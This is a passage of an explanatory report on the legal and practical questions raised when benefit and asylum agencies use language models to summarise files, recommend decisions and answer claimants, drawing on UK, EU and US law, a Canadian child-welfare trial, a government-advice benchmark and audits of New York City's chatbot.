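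The opinion adds that the Home Office probably had to investigate the tools before adopting them. The barristers think this *Tameside* duty is especially demanding here because asylum decisions can expose people to torture. The investigation would cover how often the outputs are wrong, whether decisions get worse, whether some groups fare worse than others, and whether a simpler tool would do. As a simpler tool, they suggest an index of the paragraphs in which an applicant describes being tortured, which would require the official to read the applicant's own words.

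The government's position is that a human decides. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament that April, the responsible Home Office minister stated that officials cannot use the summarisation tool to decide a claim and must read all the evidence first (Norris, 2026). Quality checks cover whether officials have considered every document. Norris was answering a question about how the department monitors missing and inaccurate information, not replying to the barristers, but the answer shows how the government sees the tool.

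If officials do what Norris described, the barristers' main objection largely disappears. They doubt that officials do, because the department's own evaluation reported a saving of 23 minutes a case, and they cannot see how the tool would save time if officials still read everything. That inference is a little hasty, because a summary can also save time by helping an official find her way through a long transcript or by reducing the typing when she writes the decision. But a written instruction to read the file does not show that a busy official has read it, and the barristers found no public evidence of any technical check. They want the software to link each point to its source and record which material the official opened.

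Such records could matter in court because an American court will not normally question an official about how carefully she studied the evidence, a rule that goes back to a later round of the *Morgan* litigation. A claimant may therefore be unable to prove that nobody read her transcript, even if she is right. A log showing that the official opened only the summary would be much better evidence, though opening the transcript would not prove that the official read it.

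A 2023 federal appeals court ruling in the Michigan fraud litigation, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*, gives agencies a counterargument. The court described the software's fraud findings as an "internal step" that had not itself deprived anyone of property. The state took the money months or years later, after notices and a chance to appeal. An agency could say the same about a summary, since no one loses anything until an official signs a denial. But the ruling was narrower than that argument. The court was deciding whether officials were personally liable for damages, and they could be liable only if earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. Only four claimants remained in the case, and none had lost ongoing benefits.

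These arguments confuse whether the preparatory output is itself a decision, which would trigger the special rules on automated decisions, with whether an error in that output makes the official's decision unlawful. An omission from a summary can make the official's decision unlawful even if the summary is not itself a decision. So although "a human decides" is a reasonable reply to the charge that a machine decided, it is a poor reply to the charge that the human did not know about the email.

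According to Open Rights Group, the Home Office did not tell applicants about the summaries because the tool is an additional aid and officials still have to review the full transcript. The barristers think fairness requires the department to disclose the tool's use and give applicants the summary, because an applicant is well placed to notice what is missing from her own account. They also rely on data protection law, which lets people see their personal data and have mistakes corrected. The law has an immigration exemption, but they cannot see how it would apply here. The data protection argument seems stronger, because a summary of Dana's interview would be personal data whether or not it counted as part of a decision. However, it is of little use to someone who does not know that the summary exists.

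### How much the official relies on the output

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Benefits agencies will mostly need the last exception. German administrative law, for example, allows fully automated decisions where a statute permits them and the official would have no discretion.

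In the *SCHUFA* case in December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an agency to argue that a decision falls outside Article 22 because an official signed it and it was therefore not "solely" automated. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender had decided. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court also worried that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the lender would be unable to.

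A model that recommends stopping benefits looks much like SCHUFA's score. If officials accept 980 of 1,000 recommendations, the agency will find it hard to argue that its staff really decide. The officials may have checked every recommendation and accepted so many because they were good, but the agency would need evidence of those checks.

The Court's reasoning in *SCHUFA*, which dealt only with a score, fits a case summary less well. A summary proposes no result, and two officials can read the same one and disagree. The worry about a gap in legal protection is also weaker where one agency holds both the summary and the file. But a summary that reads "no evidence of persecution" is close to a recommendation, and an official who reads nothing else draws very strongly on it. The Court's reasoning could plausibly extend to such a summary.

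In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had actually used her data to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the outcome might be. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to show the material to a regulator or court, which would decide how much she could see. An agency could not simply refuse, as Idaho did with its budget formula.

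That sort of explanation is hard to give for a language model. Staff can delete Dana's email from the file and run the model again to see whether the recommendation changes, but it may change for unrelated reasons. Comparing several runs with and without the email would show more reliably whether the email made a difference. The model's stated reasons would be weaker evidence than this comparison.

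Article 22 may change. The Council of the EU's *Presidency revised compromise text* (2026) shows that member states were still negotiating a wider package of amendments to EU digital and data law in April 2026.

### The AI Act and its exemption for preparatory tasks

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A separate entry covers systems that help examine asylum applications. At first sight, a summariser for either kind of claim belongs on the list.

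However, Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome. A system can qualify by performing only a preparatory task, and the Act's introductory text gives indexing, searching, text processing and translation as examples. Indexing a file easily qualifies as preparatory, but a summary that the adjudicator reads in place of the file is much harder to call preparatory, because an omission can change the result. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate things such as their health, finances or reliability.

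The supplier makes the first assessment, and it has an interest in finding that its product is exempt. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, still requires a supplier that claims the exemption to document its assessment and enter the system in an EU database. National authorities can demand to see the document. The European Commission has also drafted guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026).

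For a high-risk system used on benefit claims, four articles matter most:

- **Article 14** requires a design that lets people oversee the system. They must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias and override the output.
- **Article 26** requires the agency to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The agency must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell people when it uses the system to make or help make decisions about them.
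- **Article 27** requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use, including who might be harmed and what the agency will do if harm occurs.
- **Article 86** lets a person adversely affected by a decision based on the system's output ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

Articles 26 and 86 of the EU AI Act apply to high-risk systems even when their output only assists an official. Article 22 of the GDPR is narrower, because it covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short, because an appeal can easily last longer.

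Agencies do not yet have to comply with most of these requirements. The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation took effect on 27 July and postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules for systems listed in Annex III apply from 2 December 2027. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay covers most of the duties in Chapter III, which contains Articles 14, 26 and 27.

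It is less clear whether Article 86 of the AI Act, the right to an explanation, already applies, because it is in a different chapter from the high-risk rules. The Act's general start date has passed, but the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the high-risk rules are not yet in operation. A cautious agency would answer requests for an explanation now. The GDPR already applies in any case.

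### British statutes that allow computers to decide

In Britain, section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 expressly allows a computer to make a benefits decision, or a determination on the way to one, if an officer is responsible for the computer's operation. Parliament evidently had fixed calculations in mind. An officer can be responsible for a computer without considering Dana's reasons for leaving her job, and the section does not specify who must consider them. Counsel suggests that full automation with little supervision could show that no officer was really responsible. The Home Office cannot rely on the section for asylum claims, because they are not social security decisions.

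The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone judging that must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the result. Organisations can make many more automated decisions than before, provided that they inform the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including health, ethnicity, religion and political opinions. Disability and asylum claims contain a lot of such data, so the looser rules will often not apply to them.

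Ministers can also make regulations specifying what counts as meaningful involvement. If they said that a quick approval was enough, the special safeguards would no longer apply to a great many decisions. Officials would still have their older duty to consider the relevant evidence.

Some government guidance is stricter than the statutes. In its AI Playbook, published in February 2025, the Government Digital Service tells departments to have humans validate high-risk decisions that AI has influenced. The barristers doubt that a claimant can enforce the Playbook directly, but they expect judges to consult it when deciding what was reasonable. Central departments must also publish records of the algorithmic tools they use in making decisions. Neither asylum tool had a published record when the barristers wrote.

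### American rules on who may do the work

The main federal rules on high-impact AI are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. A system is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Use in decisions about federal benefits is presumed to qualify. An agency using such a system must test it before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight and give affected people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to make existing systems comply, although senior officials can grant waivers.

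"A principal basis" is another test of how much the official relies on the output. A recommendation to stop a payment would normally meet it. A summary might not if the adjudicator also reads the file, so the answer again depends on what the agency does in practice. The memorandum binds federal agencies, including the Social Security Administration, but not the state agency handling Dana's claim.

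Federal law restricts state agencies differently, by requiring them to use merit staff (civil servants hired for ability and protected from political pressure) for core work on unemployment and food assistance. In 2021 the Department of Labor reserved four tasks in unemployment insurance for such staff: advising a claimant about eligibility, analysing facts to make a determination, making the determination, and supervising the people who do these tasks. It also prohibited automated findings of fraud or overpayment, as Ho and colleagues recount. Read literally, this guidance could rule out a model that analyses Dana's reasons for quitting, even if an adjudicator makes the final decision.

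Yet the department's 2012 handbook accepts that some states automate minor eligibility decisions when the facts allow only one conclusion. For food assistance, the Department of Agriculture has let software prepare a case for a worker, who then makes the final decision. When Ho and colleagues surveyed the rules in late 2025, the two departments set different limits on automation, and one department's own rules were inconsistent. A state agency would be wise to get written federal approval before it uses a model to analyse the facts of a claim.

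### Duties by role

Under these laws, preparatory output matters more legally the more an official relies on it and the harder it is for her or the claimant to notice a mistake. Only some of the laws treat the output as a decision in its own right. For a summary or recommendation, the safest course is to assume it will matter legally, keep it with the file and let the claimant see it. This takes little work compared with reopening thousands of cases after a court rules that the output mattered.

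The table shows how the duties apply to the five roles a model can play. The AI Act duties it lists start in December 2027, except for the adviser's, which already applies. Liability for wrong advice is a separate matter.

| Model's role | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Unemployment guidance reserves advice on a claimant's eligibility for merit staff | Playbook tells departments to label automated replies | AI Act requires suppliers to make clear that people are dealing with AI |
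| Intake and sorting clerk | Agency must preserve the right to a hearing when it sorts an appeal | Agency must keep personal data accurate and respect appeal rights | Simple sorting may be exempt from the high-risk rules, but the supplier must document and register the system |
| Summariser | Adjudicator must consider the evidence; agency must let the claimant answer the case against her | Adjudicator must consider all relevant material; a duty to disclose the summary is likely but untested | Claimant can see and correct personal data; high-risk duties apply unless the task is truly preparatory |
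| Drafter of reasons or recommendations | Notice must give the real reasons; a recommendation may be high-impact in a federal agency | Official must exercise her own judgment and give adequate reasons | Article 22 may apply if officials draw strongly on a recommendation; high-risk duties are likely |
| Decider | Due process applies in full; unemployment guidance prohibits automated fraud and overpayment findings | Section 2 permits computer decisions on benefits; Articles 22A to 22D add safeguards and limit the use of sensitive data | Agency normally needs a law that authorises the decision and provides safeguards; claimant can demand an explanation |

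## Deciding which tasks the model may do

The law requires an official to exercise her own judgement and not to fetter it, but offers little guidance on which parts of her work call for judgement. An agency has to decide this before it gives a model any of the work. Some tasks that look clerical, such as choosing which facts go into a summary, require judgement, and research on how officials use discretion helps to identify them.

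### How discretion moved away from the front line

*Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the political scientist Michael Lipsky, is the classic account of how front-line officials use discretion. Teachers, police officers and welfare workers have more cases than they have time for, and their rules are too general to settle each one. They cope by inventing routines, such as making people queue, taking easy cases first and sorting claimants into familiar types. The Colorado adjudicators' spreadsheets of stock questions are a mild example. Lipsky argued that, over thousands of cases, these routines become the policy the public receives. Discretion lets officials allow for unforeseen circumstances but also act on prejudice.

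Computers later took over much of this work. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, argued that in some large agencies the front-line official had vanished and discretion had moved to system analysts and software designers, who never meet a claimant. Robodebt fits this description well, since the people who chose to average annual pay settled Leah Brennan's case without seeing it.

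How much this matters depends on what we want from the agency. *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983), the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw's study of America's disability benefits programme, describes three models of administrative justice. Under bureaucratic rationality, officials apply the legislature's rules accurately, consistently and cheaply. Under professional treatment, a trained person works out what the client needs, as a doctor would. Under moral judgement, a neutral person hears the parties and decides who deserves what, as a court does. Real programmes mix the three. Checking Dana Whitlock's wages against a threshold is bureaucratic rationality, and a computer does it well. Choosing between her account and the care home's is closer to moral judgement, and even if a program predicted the right outcome, it would not have given her a hearing.

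Matthew Young, Justin Bullock and Jesse Lecy brought AI into this discussion in 2019 with the term "artificial discretion", for software that makes the non-trivial decisions in a task. They compare software with officials task by task, and expect it to handle more cases, cost less and sometimes decide better, but they worry about fairness, managers' control over the system and public acceptance. Comparing task by task is sensible, but someone must first recognise which tasks need judgement. Language models make that harder, because a request like "summarise this file" sounds clerical even though it requires judgement.

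### Where the judgement sits

Suppose Dana's case were different and she applied for unemployment benefits five weeks late. Her state lets an adjudicator backdate a claim if the claimant had "good cause" for the delay. Without backdating, Dana would lose $2,000, at $400 a week. Her mother was in hospital for the first two weeks, and then the agency's chatbot told her that people who quit cannot claim. The agency uses a language model to read late claims and recommend whether to accept the excuse.

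Agency staff or contractors write the prompt, which is the set of standing instructions that the program sends to the model with every claim. If the prompt defines good cause as "serious illness, a death in the family or a failure of the agency's website", Dana's reasons don't qualify, and whoever wrote that definition has largely decided her case.

The program may also search the agency's manuals and add relevant passages to the prompt. Somebody chose which manuals to include and how many passages to fetch. If the search misses a paragraph about wrong advice from the agency, the model may answer as though it did not exist. A similar error occurred in Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, a set of experiments that researchers at Georgetown University published in 2025. Their document collection lacked the passage on how long Georgia approves food assistance before a household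 must renew, and the model gave the wrong period.

The vendor's training choices affect how the model interprets a word like "reasonable", which no manual fully defines. The agency can't inspect those choices, and if the vendor replaces the model, recommendations may change even though nobody at the agency has changed the prompt. The adjudicator can accept, rewrite or ignore the output, and she is the only one who makes her choices with Dana's file in front of her.

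### Why a prompt can work as an unpublished rule

If a prompt defines good cause for filing late, that definition applies to every late claim and changes who gets paid, as a regulation would. Because a regulation is public, claimants' lawyers can read it, argue that it is narrower than the statute and ask a court to strike it down. They can't challenge a prompt they have never seen, and whoever wrote the definition may only have been trying to make the output shorter.

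American law often requires an agency to consult the public before it makes a binding rule. Ho and colleagues, discussing federal letters to state agencies, note that courts generally expect consultation when a rule binds officials and removes their discretion. A prompt arguably has the same effect if adjudicators nearly always follow the model. The Arkansas home-care ruling supports this argument, since the state lost for failing to tell the public properly about its algorithm. An agency could reply that a prompt is only an internal working aid, which is fair if adjudicators do depart from the model's output.

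Small edits to the prompt can have large effects. Suppose the agency runs 200 old late claims through the system, and the model recommends accepting 120 of the excuses. Someone then deletes the words "or any similar reason" from the prompt, and the number falls to 84, so at least 36 claimants have lost a favourable recommendation. Some of the change could be due to chance, so the agency should run each version several times.

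Publishing the prompt helps, but nobody can tell from the wording alone how the model will apply it. The agency should also publish results on a fixed set of test claims, have a named policy official approve each change to the prompt, and keep dated copies of every version. It may have good reason to withhold instructions for detecting fraud, but not its definition of good cause.

### A trial in Canadian child welfare

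*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model on professional judgement. The researchers worked with a child welfare agency in a large Canadian city that suspected it was staying involved with some families for too long. Its caseworkers agree a service plan with each family, listing activities such as learning to control anger, and then record every visit, call and email in a case note. The researchers wanted to know whether software could assess from the notes how the plan was going.

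The researchers had 52,748 notes on 720 families. They first used BERTopic, a program that groups texts with similar meanings, to find themes such as health, custody and school. Then they picked 100 families, 25 from each quarter of the range of case lengths, and ran their 6,031 notes through Llama 3.1, which was small enough to run on local machines, so the notes stayed private. They prompted the model to summarise each note and answer strictly yes or no to whether the note indicated progress towards completing or working on a planned activity. One researcher labelled all the notes by hand and took the ambiguous ones to two co-authors who worked at the agency.

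| Length of case | Agreement with the human labels | Cohen's kappa | Irrelevant notes that the model marked relevant | Relevant notes that the model missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 80.4% | 0.60 | 26.5% | 13.5% |
| 146–232 days | 78.2% | 0.55 | 32.4% | 13.5% |
| 233–387 days | 72.7% | 0.40 | 47.0% | 14.6% |
| 388–840 days | 73.0% | 0.47 | 38.2% | 13.4% |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. In the cases lasting 233 to 387 days, the model and the researcher agreed on 72.7% of notes. Given how often each of them answered yes, chance alone would have produced about 54.3%. Kappa is the part of the remaining gap that the model closed:

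(72.7 − 54.3) / (100 − 54.3) = 0.40.

Notes were about equally long in all four groups, so longer texts did not cause the drop. The longer cases more often involved courts, children living away from home and unforeseen problems. In one example, the plan was to improve contact between family members, but a parent was then put under house arrest and could not visit the child.

The model did better at tracing themes. In the longest cases, notes about health and conflict within the plan became rarer, while notes about legal trouble and health problems outside it became more common. A supervisor could use that pattern to identify a plan that needs rewriting. But the researchers only spot-checked the theme labels, and they relied on the human labels to tell which notes fell within the plan.

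Some of the errors look fixable. The researchers had removed names to protect privacy, so the model often could not tell which parent was supposed to do what. It also missed a note about a psychiatric admission because it did not connect a hospital's initials and a "Form 1" with mental health care. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and today's leading models are far more capable, so these error rates are weak evidence of what an agency would get now.

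Even a better model would face questions on which people at the agency could disagree. One family's plan said that the agency would engage the parents with a mediator. The parents were fighting, and the caseworker reluctantly did the mediating herself. The agency's co-authors explained that managers might not count this as progress on the plan, because mediation is not a caseworker's job, but that it might count because caseworkers often do such things to build trust with families. A live tool with a strict yes-or-no prompt would settle this disagreement the same way for many families, perhaps without anyone at the agency realising that there had been a choice to make.

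Moon and colleagues conclude that language models should support caseworkers rather than replace them. The models' error rates alone could not establish this, since a better model might make fewer errors. The mediator case is stronger evidence, because an agency cannot measure a model's accuracy until its own people agree on the right answer.

### Three ways to use the same model

An agency could have a model judge the case. Nevada has come close with a planned tool for unemployment appeals, which reads the hearing transcript and the evidence and recommends an outcome. According to Ho and colleagues, the tool would reportedly cut the time for a determination from several hours to five minutes, and officials stress that a human referee reviews every determination. If the five minutes include that review, the referee would hardly have time to read the transcript. A model that judges cases can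 take account of unusual facts, but its errors are scattered and hard to find.

A model can instead assist an adjudicator who still judges the case, such as by finding passages in the file or drafting questions. The adjudicator can correct what she sees, but the time saved may be small. When Connecticut introduced a simpler, rule-based bot to prepare food-assistance renewals, the average number of days to a decision rose. Officials thought staff distrusted the bot and repeated its work because they had been poorly trained. Days to a decision also depend on how quickly claimants reply, so the increase is weak evidence about how much time staff spent.

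The remaining design, called rules as code, uses the model before any claim arrives. The model translates the policy manual into fixed rules or program code, people check the result, and ordinary software then applies it to claims. The Digital Government Hub experiments tested parts of this approach with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on food assistance (SNAP) and Medicaid policy.

When researchers gave the model official manuals and asked for summaries and answers about eligibility, its output was mostly accurate but left a lot out. Every state's average score was above 4 out of 5 for accuracy and below 3.2 for completeness. The model did better at extracting individual rules. The researchers had it fill in a template of items such as income limits for SNAP in Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. Working from its training alone, the model got none of the income and asset limits right. With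 relevant passages from the manuals, it filled in everything correctly except for a few items, such as Georgia's renewal period.

Writing the program was harder. The researchers asked for code to decide whether a SNAP applicant in Georgia had to register for work. Code from a short prompt gave wrong answers, and code from detailed instructions was partly correct. The worst results came from splitting the job into a summary, an outline and then code. The summary left out exemptions for some people in their fifties, the outline exempted every carer without checking whom they cared for, and the final program did not run. Current models write much better code, but if an early summary left out an exemption, the program would still lack it, even if it ran without errors.

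Rules as code makes oversight easier because policy staff can check one set of rules thoroughly and test it on standard cases, instead of checking thousands of separate outputs. The agency can also publish the rules, although no American agency had released its eligibility code as open source when the Georgetown researchers wrote. The main risk is a mistake like Robodebt's, which produces a wrong result for everyone it affects. Fixed rules also can't do much with a phrase like "good cause", which legislatures use because they can't list every excuse in advance.

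### How far should an agency go?

Supporters of wider use point first to long waits. Minnesota officials said the federal funding formula implied about 4,000 staff for the pandemic's unemployment claims, but the agency had about 1,500. New adjudicators need six to eight weeks of formal training and often much longer to become competent. Ho and colleagues repeat the story of a California employee who still called himself "the new guy" after 17 years. The process is also slow and laborious for claimants. When independent researchers made 2,000 calls to government offices in 2021, fewer than 40% of those to unemployment agencies reached a person. Food-assistance applicants need an interview, which is often available only during working hours. The Colorado trial also found that officials given the same file don't always agree.

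Opponents answer that consistency has no value if the model is consistently wrong, and that a claimant can sometimes persuade an official to consider what the form left out. Moon and colleagues add that governments are adopting these tools to do more with less, so they may use them to justify further cuts while people who fall through gaps in the rules remain without help. They also warn that restrictive contracts can stop staff from learning how a vendor's model works. But refusing the technology doesn't help people who can't get through by telephone.

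Ho and colleagues take a middle position. They want technology to assist civil servants, and they want agencies to compare its performance with that of staff doing the same work. They also argue that testing only new tools makes it harder to change the existing service but no harder to keep it, however bad it is. Regularly testing the existing service as well would correct this, but would take more resources.

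Wisconsin's experience illustrates the case for regular testing. During the pandemic, the state's unemployment agency and Google trained a predictive model on past decisions to help clear a backlog of 770,000 claims. The model could release a claim that was on hold or leave it for staff, but it could not deny one. State auditors later projected weekly error rates from 5.5% to 26.8%. The agency had checked the model's accuracy only while designing it, and rejected the auditors' call for regular testing. The agency also credited the model with clearing the backlog, but a rough estimate by Ho and colleagues suggests that it released less than a quarter of the holds lifted in that period.

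Letting software approve claims but never refuse them is a good, inexpensive safeguard. It doesn't remove all risk to claimants, because someone paid by mistake may have to repay money she has already spent. Staff may also come to treat the claims the software doesn't approve as suspect.

The middle position seems right for work that has a correct answer. In a case like the reluctant mediator, the agency first has to decide what it wants, which it can't determine by testing.

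### Sorting the tasks

An agency can sort its work by breaking a job into tasks and asking these questions about each:

1. **How much legal judgement does it take?** Give several experienced adjudicators the same old files, separately. If they reach the same answers for the same reasons, fixed rules will probably do. The federal unemployment handbook's test, that the facts must lead to only one conclusion, is a good standard here. If the adjudicators disagree, either the policy is unclear and the agency should clarify it publicly, or the task needs an official.
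2. **Can the agency undo a mistake in time?** A badly drafted question costs a few days. A wrongly refused claim may cost someone her home before the appeal.
3. **Would anyone notice the mistake?** An adjudicator can see that a draft question is odd, but perhaps only the claimant can spot a gap in a summary, and only if she gets a copy.

Ordinary code, which a model can help to write, should do the tasks that need no judgement. Where a task needs judgement, an official should decide, and a model can prepare the material if somebody is likely to catch its mistakes in time. If a mistake would be hard to notice and hard to undo, the agency should redesign the task before using a model, for example by linking every line of a summary to its source or by continuing payments during a review. It could relax this requirement for preparatory work if tests show that the model makes far fewer mistakes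 than staff, whose own omissions are often just as hard to see.

Dana's late claim breaks down like this:

| Task | Legal judgement | If it goes wrong | Who would notice | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the weeks of delay | None | Easy to correct | Claimant, from the notice | Ordinary code |
| Find her explanation and evidence in the file | Some, in choosing what is relevant | Correctable until the decision | Claimant, if she gets a copy | Model, with links to the file |
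| Draft questions about gaps | Little | A few days' delay | Adjudicator | Model, with the adjudicator editing |
| Accept an excuse that agency records prove, such as a long website failure | None, once a published rule covers it | State overpays and may ask for the money back | Auditor | Ordinary code, which can accept but not refuse |
| Decide whether any other excuse is good cause | A great deal | Claimant loses money she may need for rent | Claimant, if the notice gives the real reason | Adjudicator |
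| Calculate the back payment | None | Easy to correct | Claimant | Ordinary code |

The model finds the hospital's letter and Dana's screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and drafts a question asking Dana when she learned that the answer was wrong. She replies that a friend told her on a Thursday and she applied the next day. The adjudicator then has to decide two questions on which another adjudicator might disagree: whether it was reasonable for Dana to believe the chatbot, and whether two excuses that each cover part of the delay add up to good cause for all five weeks.

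If the agency finds that many claimants got the same wrong answer from its chatbot, it could publish a rule that bad advice from the chatbot always counts as good cause. Ordinary code could then accept those claims by checking the chatbot's records, if the agency had kept them.

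## Checking the advice given to claimants

Wrong advice can stop people from applying, which leaves them with no decision to appeal. Dana Whitlock applied only because a friend corrected the chatbot's statement that people who quit their jobs cannot claim. Others who get such an answer may never apply, and the agency's count of denials would not include them.

*AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (Jo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which about half of the people eligible for food assistance wrongly thought they were not. Big Issue's *Government launches new AI chatbot* gives an estimate that people in Britain leave about £24 billion of benefits and other support unclaimed each year. A chatbot that gives accurate advice could therefore help many people, but one that wrongly tells them they are ineligible would confirm a mistake they were already inclined to make.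 To find out how often a chatbot makes this error, the agency has to test it with questions whose answers the agency already knows.

### CitizenQuery-UK

*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for government advice, meaning a fixed set of test questions with reference answers. The researchers collected 2,781 pages from gov.uk, the British government's website, and gave them to a language model, Qwen 2.5. The model wrote questions that a particular kind of person might ask, along with answers that the page supported. The imaginary askers differed in age, education, income, occupation, computer skills and part of the UK. Machine-written questions tend to be stiff and grammatical, so the researchers based the phrasing on real posts from online forums, mainly Reddit. The benchmark contains 22,066 questions and answers, and three people checked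 a sample of 100.

Eleven models then answered some of the questions from their training alone, without searching gov.uk. Seven models got 7,355 questions each, and four OpenAI models got 500. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, split each answer into separate claims and compared them with the facts in the reference answer. The score combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's claims that the reference answer supports. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference answer, capped at 1.

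Suppose the reference answer to Dana's question contains eight facts. A chatbot makes ten claims, and the reference supports eight of them. Precision is 0.8, recall is 1, and the score is

2 × 0.8 × 1 / (0.8 + 1) = 0.89.

This formula can miss omissions in benefits advice because recall counts supported claims without checking that they cover different facts. If two of the eight claims repeat the same fact, the chatbot has left another fact out, but recall is still 1. The missing fact could be that people who quit for a good reason can claim benefits, in which case Dana would lose hers even though the answer scored 0.89.

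The table shows six of the models. The means of the other five fell within the same range.

| Model | Mean score | Median score | Standard deviation | Extra claims per answer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 16.6 | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 6.7 | 0.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 6.6 | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 5.4 | 0.8% |
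| GPT-5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 14.2 | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 5.7 | 1.4% |

Typical answers scored well, but a minority scored very badly, which pulled the means below the medians. GPT-5.2 had one of the best medians and one of the widest spreads. A model that scored 0.96 on five answers out of six and zero on the sixth would have nearly the same mean and standard deviation as GPT-5.2. Some of the very low scores may be due to errors by the small judging model or to a bad reference answer, so somebody should read those answers before drawing conclusions.

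Some of the errors were certainly real, as examples from the Open Data Institute, the London research group that led the work, show. GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, described Guardian's Allowance as a benefit for guardians of a child who had died, when it is for people raising a child whose parents have died. It also stated that anyone receiving other benefits for the child was ineligible, although a guardian normally has to qualify for Child Benefit to get the allowance. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly stated that a parent needs a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a birth certificate. Qwen3 32B told a pregnant woman that she could get a maternity grant in Scotland, where that grant does not exist. She would probably discover the error when she applied, but a guardian who believed GPT-OSS-20B's answer would not apply at all.

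The models also wrote far more than needed. Claude 4.5 Haiku made nearly 17 more claims per answer than the reference contained. It still had the highest mean score, which suggests that many of its claims repeated the same facts or that the judging model was lenient. Six models gave shorter answers when shown three sample answers, but five of the six became less accurate, some only slightly. An agency that tells its chatbot to be brief should therefore test it again. The models almost never replied that they did not know, and so few refusals were detected that many of them may have been false positives.

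These scores are for models from 2024 and 2025. Anthropic's current small model is Haiku 5.5, OpenAI has moved on to GPT-6.2 and Google to Gemini 4, and Kimi K3.1 has replaced Kimi K2. An official chatbot also looks up government pages before it answers, which the tested models could not do. The benchmark is therefore more useful now as a method than as a ranking, and its reference answers need regular updating because benefit rules change.

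### What applicants do with the answers

Jo and colleagues interviewed ten Americans who had applied for food assistance and been refused at least once. Each read a sample rejection letter and questioned a prototype chatbot that used OpenAI's GPT-4o and an official policy manual. The researchers instructed the chatbot to admit uncertainty and warn of possible errors, and they also stressed this risk to the participants.

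One study examined how such a chatbot would affect administrative burden, the effort and distress of dealing with an agency. Participants expected to spend less time on hold and to understand their letters better. Some also expected to feel less ashamed, because they could ask a machine anything without taking up an official's time. But the chatbot would also create new work. One participant said she would double-check an answer on the website and call the office, which would put her back in the telephone queue. Others worried about who would see their information, or feared that a machine would apply the rules more strictly than a person.

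Five of the ten volunteers, all from one Reddit forum, accepted the chatbot's answers without checking them, despite the warnings. The sample is too small and narrow to show how common this is, but nine of the ten had a bachelor's or professional degree, and on average they rated their digital skills at 4 out of 5. If people like these do not check, an agency should not count on its other claimants to do so.

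### Tests of official chatbots

New York City's MyCity chatbot, whose errors about housing vouchers were discussed earlier, is the best-documented failure. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recounts that reporters also found it telling employers they could take a share of workers' tips and shops they could refuse cash, both of which are illegal in the city. The mayor at the time admitted that some answers were wrong but kept the chatbot online, according to the Associated Press's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024). The city added disclaimers, and in March 2025 it extended the chatbot from business questions to government services in general.

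The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) reports that the chatbot gave inconsistent answers after these repairs. When auditors asked how a business should dispose of its trash, it replied that it had no information, but when they repeated the question in the same words, it gave a detailed answer. It gave no useful reply to a question about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old" but answered when they wrote "5 year old kid". Typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the result. The auditors noted that this might particularly affect people with learning disabilities and those who speak English as a second language.

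The city claimed more than 95% accuracy, but it had divided by a count of recorded prompts that was smaller than the number of questions people had asked. When the auditors divided by all the questions, accuracy for August 2025 was between 84.8% and 92.7%. Those figures still left out answers that city staff had marked as having "room for improvement".

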